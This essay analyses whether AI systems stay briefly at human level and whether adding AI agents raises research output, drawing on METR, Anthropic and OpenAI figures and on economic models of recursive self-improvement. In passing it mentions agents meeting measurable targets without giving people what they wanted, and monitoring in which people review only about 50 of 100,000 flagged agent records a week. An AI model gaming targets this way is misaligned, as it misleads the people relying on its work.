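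Skills could spend less time in the human range if AI speeds up its own development. METR found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, a skill that would have spent two years in the human range would spend about 13 months there. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, while Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending appears to explain much of it.

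If each AI skill stays near human level only briefly, there may never be a period when all of them are near it at once. That would require the last skill to enter the human range before the first one leaves. Chess and image classification were not in the range together, because chess programs were already better than any person by the time image classifiers got as good as a beginner. Suppose ten skills enter the range one year apart and each stays for three years. Only about three would be near human level at any time, and the others would be well above or well below it. If each stayed for ten years, all ten would overlap, but only for a year.

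This matters most for estimates based on a stable period of human-level AI. In Karnofsky's estimate, 300 million copies each work for a year. If the leading models rose above the human range after six months, his figure would describe only the first half of that year, and the models would be more capable in the second half. The lower-bound claim could still hold, but a plan that relied on AI staying at human level might fail. For example, if a government spent three years retraining people for jobs that human-level AI did badly, the models might learn those jobs in the meantime.

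Human-level systems might stay in use much longer in workplaces than in laboratories, though. An insurer may prefer a cheap model that can assess claims to an expensive one that could do far more. OpenAI already uses price as a selling point, claiming that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. So analysts could reasonably assume a lasting human-level period when estimating what happens to claims handlers, but be badly wrong to assume one for AI research or cyberattacks, where having the most capable model matters most.

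### Results that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could provide useful evidence by publishing the same breakdown of research tasks every few months. Analysts would need to compare failure rates, because success rates converge automatically as they approach 100%. Agents now fail at 21% of monitoring tasks and 75% of the hardest programming tasks, so they fail 3.6 times as often at the programming. If those rates fell to 3% and 40%, the gap would shrink from 54 percentage points to 37, but agents would fail about 13 times as often at the programming, which would count as growing more uneven. If the rates fell to 10% and 20%, agents would fail only twice as often at the programming, and the weaker skill would be catching up.

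Starting scores on new tests would also be informative, provided that people find the tests easy and the designers don't choose tasks by looking for AI failures. Models had nearly mastered the first ARC-AGI test when they scored about 0.5% on the third. If leading models keep starting near zero on tests like that, they probably have many other weaknesses that nobody has looked for. If several independent groups each write such a test and the models match people on the first attempt every time, Marcus's position would become very hard to defend.

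The most direct test of transfer would be to give METR's design task to human researchers and to a model trained only on checkable tasks, and have METR's staff mark the proposals without knowing who had written them. If the staff found the model's proposals as useful as the researchers', skill at checkable work would have carried over to judgement, and human level would be a reasonable minimum for the next generation of systems. If models reached 95% on the Remote Labor Index and METR's staff still rejected all their proposals, an analyst would do better to estimate the effects of systems that are excellent at freelance work but can't judge what is worth working on.

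## Evidence on whether more AI work produces more output

The stand-in claim requires a million copies of an AI researcher to be about as useful as a million people, and the lower-bound claim requires their work to reach the rest of the world. By late 2026, companies were running enough AI agents to provide some early evidence on both claims.

### Returns to parallel work

Doubling the number of researchers in a laboratory rarely doubles what it discovers. Some duplicate each other's experiments, and others wait for a colleague's results. Economists often represent this by raising the number of workers to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, 100 times as many workers produce 10 times as much (100^0.5 = 10), so the average worker produces a tenth as much as before.

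MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "stepping on toes" effect. They raise research effort to the power of 0.75, so 100 times the effort yields about 30 times the progress. They treat this effect separately from "fishing out", the tendency for discoveries to get harder once people have made the easy ones. By one estimate they cite, the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate.

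Both effects apply to people too, so they don't contradict the stand-in claim. But an analyst who finds that AI could multiply the research workforce by 1,000 shouldn't expect 1,000 times the progress.

Even a power of 0.75 may overestimate the progress that very large workforces make. Once copies are doing all the work that can be done at the same time, the remaining steps have to happen in order. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore consider another rule, in which progress grows with the logarithm of effort. They match it to a power of 0.75 for small increases in effort, but it soon gives less progress as effort grows.

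| Increase in workers | Progress at power 0.5 | Progress at power 0.75 | Progress under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 32,000 times | 11 times |

If Epoch AI's seven million digital workers joined the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies, AI research would speed up about 140-fold if it scales with the workforce to the power of 0.75, but only about sixfold under the logarithmic rule. Nobody has seen a research workforce grow that much, so the choice between the rules is mostly guesswork. In this example, that choice changes the answer more than a fortyfold disagreement about the number of digital workers would.

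### How copies differ from people

Copies of an AI model may get in each other's way less than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect arises because the most able people tend to become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. The millionth copy is as able as the first, which would put the right power for AI closer to 1. Copies also don't need years of training, and they can read each other's notes almost instantly, which should reduce duplicated work.

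However, copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a company asks many copies how promising a research idea is and averages their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, then *n* copies are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth about five opinions, and a million copies are worth just under ten. People who trained at the same university share errors too, but copies of one model learned everything from the same material. This matters most when the copies are judging something together. It matters much less if each copy fixes a different bug, and a company could reduce it by using models from several developers.

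Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment in which parallel agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents, which shared their findings as they went, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

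If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents worked ten times as many hours and scored about four times as high. The agents' score had little room left to rise, so nobody can tell how much the extra hours contributed, even though the result looks like diminishing returns. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

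### What AI companies report about their own research

Most evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI, and outsiders can check very little of it.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its main codebase) in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. It says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, also warns that people find it hard to give well-calibrated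 answers to such surveys.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead concluded from the code figures that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers produce, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

The assumption about concise code matters. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking the results. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.56 of a week, so the engineer finishes 1.8 times as much. Merged code would also rise only 1.8-fold. An eightfold rise would require either faster deciding and checking or much more code per project.

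Anthropic gives some support for the latter explanation by saying that its staff now use Claude for work that otherwise wouldn't have happened. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Counting this as four years of engineering probably exaggerates its value, because Anthropic had presumably never considered it worth four years of anybody's time.

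Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development on its R&D Automation Index, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the measured work, but does none of it entirely by itself.

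The index covers about 15,000 tasks sampled from July's internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated each was. An obvious weakness is that the model is assessing its own contribution. The index also measures who does the work, not how much work gets done. If Claude led every task but took as long as the staff used to, the index would rise to 100% without any increase in output.

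Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. In September, however, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. These reports allow a rough test of the stand-in claim. Even if Anthropic had 10,000 research staff, agents worth one person each would have quadrupled its workforce. The real number of staff was probably far lower, since all the leading AI companies together had roughly 10,000 a year earlier. With a quadrupled workforce, progress would have doubled if it scaled with the workforce to the power of 0.5 or followed the logarithmic rule, and nearly tripled if the power were 0.75.

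The simplest explanation is that the average agent contributed much less than a researcher. Many agents may only have been looking up a file or running a test for another agent. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could also have slowed everyone's work, and research done in August may not improve a finished model for months.

The lack of a doubling is still consistent with the claims about individual productivity. If every researcher at Anthropic produced twice as much, the effect would resemble having twice as many researchers. If progress scales with the square root of the number of researchers, that would make it only about 1.4 times as fast.

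### Whether agents can do research unsupervised

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence is less impressive for deciding which tasks are worth doing, which is a different skill.

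Anthropic describes a similar division. Whenever it releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups don't translate into faster training of real models. In this test, Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, and it says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

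Anthropic has also studied smaller decisions, starting with 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But on 127 other occasions when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher could use such a model to catch bad decisions, but would often do worse by always following its suggestions.

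### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's contributions to AI research would make progress keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, better AI does more research, the research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Progress accelerates if

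return to research × research gained from better AI × AI gained from better algorithms > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index, which makes the last number 6.5 in their units. Each extra point must therefore raise research output by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

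Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI has since made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as they report, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate. If productivity only doubled, each point added about 4%. If each point had added 15%, engineers would now be about nine times as productive.

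A weaker loop still speeds up algorithmic progress. At 9% per point, the loop's strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. If people improved algorithms by 1%, the better AI that resulted would add another 0.59%, the next improved AI would add another 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The total stays finite because each addition is only about 0.59 times the last.

The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been increasing. If the first eight points had each added 3% and the last eight 15%, the total would still be nearly fourfold, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. So the calculation is good evidence that progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over the whole period, but weaker evidence about the latest models.

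They also explain how a real acceleration could fade. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. The total computing needed falls only to 50.5% of the original amount, so training becomes less than twice as efficient. Experiments could be another bottleneck. By an estimate they cite, 90% of the computing OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and agents with more ideas would need more computing to test them.

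Even if AI research did accelerate, the effect on the wider economy might be small. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" skills, which help with improving algorithms, from "broad" skills, which are useful elsewhere. If skill at checkable tasks transfers poorly to other work, AI might keep getting better at finding algorithms without getting better at nursing or law.

### Software, firms and workers

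Programmers adopted AI agents early, so software should be one of the first industries to show whether more AI work produces more output. Anthropic notes that programmers made about one billion commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, in all of 2025. By mid-2026, they and their agents were making 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

Commits measure activity, though, and a rise in commits doesn't necessarily mean more finished products. If a 14-fold rise in commits only doubled the number of programs released, the number of programs would be proportional to commits raised to a power of about 0.26. At that rate, 100 times the commits would produce only about three times as many programs.

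Some of the extra commits may be useless. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper Clark summarises in *Import AI 447*, argues that people's limited capacity to check AI's work will hold back growth. It warns of a "hollow economy" in which agents meet every measurable target without giving people what they wanted. Clark suspected that AI had written parts of the paper, but the warning is still reasonable. A company that judged its programmers by commits would think they had become much more productive, even if its customers saw no difference.

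Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies that their firms would need about 0.6% less labour.

Some of the benefit may never appear in firms' results. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that measured how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The experiments suggest that users gain substantially more from chatbots than the companies providing them earn in revenue. Similarly, if every insurer can process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut prices, passing the benefit to their customers.

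Slow adoption could also hide an effect. If a fifth of firms used AI and each became 5% more productive, average productivity across equally sized firms would rise by only 1%, which would be easy to miss among other changes in the economy.

Employment figures would be hard to interpret even if they showed a clear effect. New employees often do well-defined tasks under supervision, much like OpenAI's research intern, so AI might reduce the hiring of graduates first. But a firm that uses AI instead of hiring a graduate may produce as much as before at a lower cost. A fall in graduate hiring would therefore be better evidence that AI can replace some workers than that it increases output.

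### Bottlenecks or insufficient ability

These results have two plausible explanations. Bottlenecks may already be limiting what extra AI work can achieve. If so, human-level AI might also have less effect than expected, and the lower-bound claim would be in doubt. Alternatively, today's systems may still be well below human level, in which case their modest effects are weak evidence of what human-level systems would do.

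Some apparent bottlenecks exist because current AI isn't capable enough. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck because engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. But reviewing code is a cognitive task, so human-level AI could by definition do it at least as well as they can. The bottleneck would remain only if people insisted on checking the code themselves. Anthropic has already stopped insisting on human checks for much of its monitoring. Mint reports that the company's automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further review, and that people see only about 50 of them.

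Computing power for experiments is a more serious bottleneck, because a brilliant researcher needs it as much as a mediocre one. Customers' attention is another. If people already have as many apps as they want, even excellent new ones might not increase total downloads.

Insufficient ability explains the evidence from AI companies rather better. Anthropic says Claude's main weakness in research is its judgement about what to work on, and more computing power for experiments wouldn't obviously fix that. Anthropic also found in January 2026 that Claude succeeded less often on user tasks that would take a person longer. If agents often fail at long tasks, 30,000 of them can easily produce less than a few thousand people do.

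Software is harder to judge. Slow adoption is less of an obstacle in software, since Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. If releases have risen much less than commits, agents might be writing code that isn't good enough to release, or programmers might not be finding enough products worth releasing. Flat downloads would suggest a lack of demand, but people might also ignore new software because it is bad.

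It is too early to tell for the rest of the economy. Anthropic says today's models are still at an early stage of spreading through it, and as long as that is true, both explanations predict small effects.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would compare the effects of adding agents and adding people. A company could randomly assign research teams to get more staff, more agents or neither, while keeping each team's computing power for experiments the same. If extra people helped and extra agents didn't, the problem would be the agents. If neither helped, the teams must be short of something other than workers. If both helped about equally, the claim that agents can stand in for people would have passed its first proper test.

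Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that randomly vary staff and computing power, but recognise that these are expensive. As a cheaper option, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers may guess badly, but if most said that doubling the researchers would hardly help, that would be a reason to doubt that adding a million copies of an AI would help much.

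Researchers could also compare coding activity with software releases as models improve. If activity kept doubling while releases barely rose, a bottleneck would be the more likely explanation. If releases lagged at first and then began to catch up, the earlier models were probably too weak to finish the software they started. Downloads or sales would be a better measure than releases, because agents can quickly release many useless programs.

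AI companies could easily provide the most useful data. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much the companies spend running AI for their own research. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, readers can't tell whether the current share is large or small. If Anthropic published its spending alongside its index, analysts could see how much each extra dollar of AI work adds to progress. Suppose the share of work led by Claude rose from 26% to 80%, outside researchers agreed that the work was as good as that of Anthropic's own staff, and progress still hadn't doubled. It would then be very hard to attribute the shortfall to the agents' performance.
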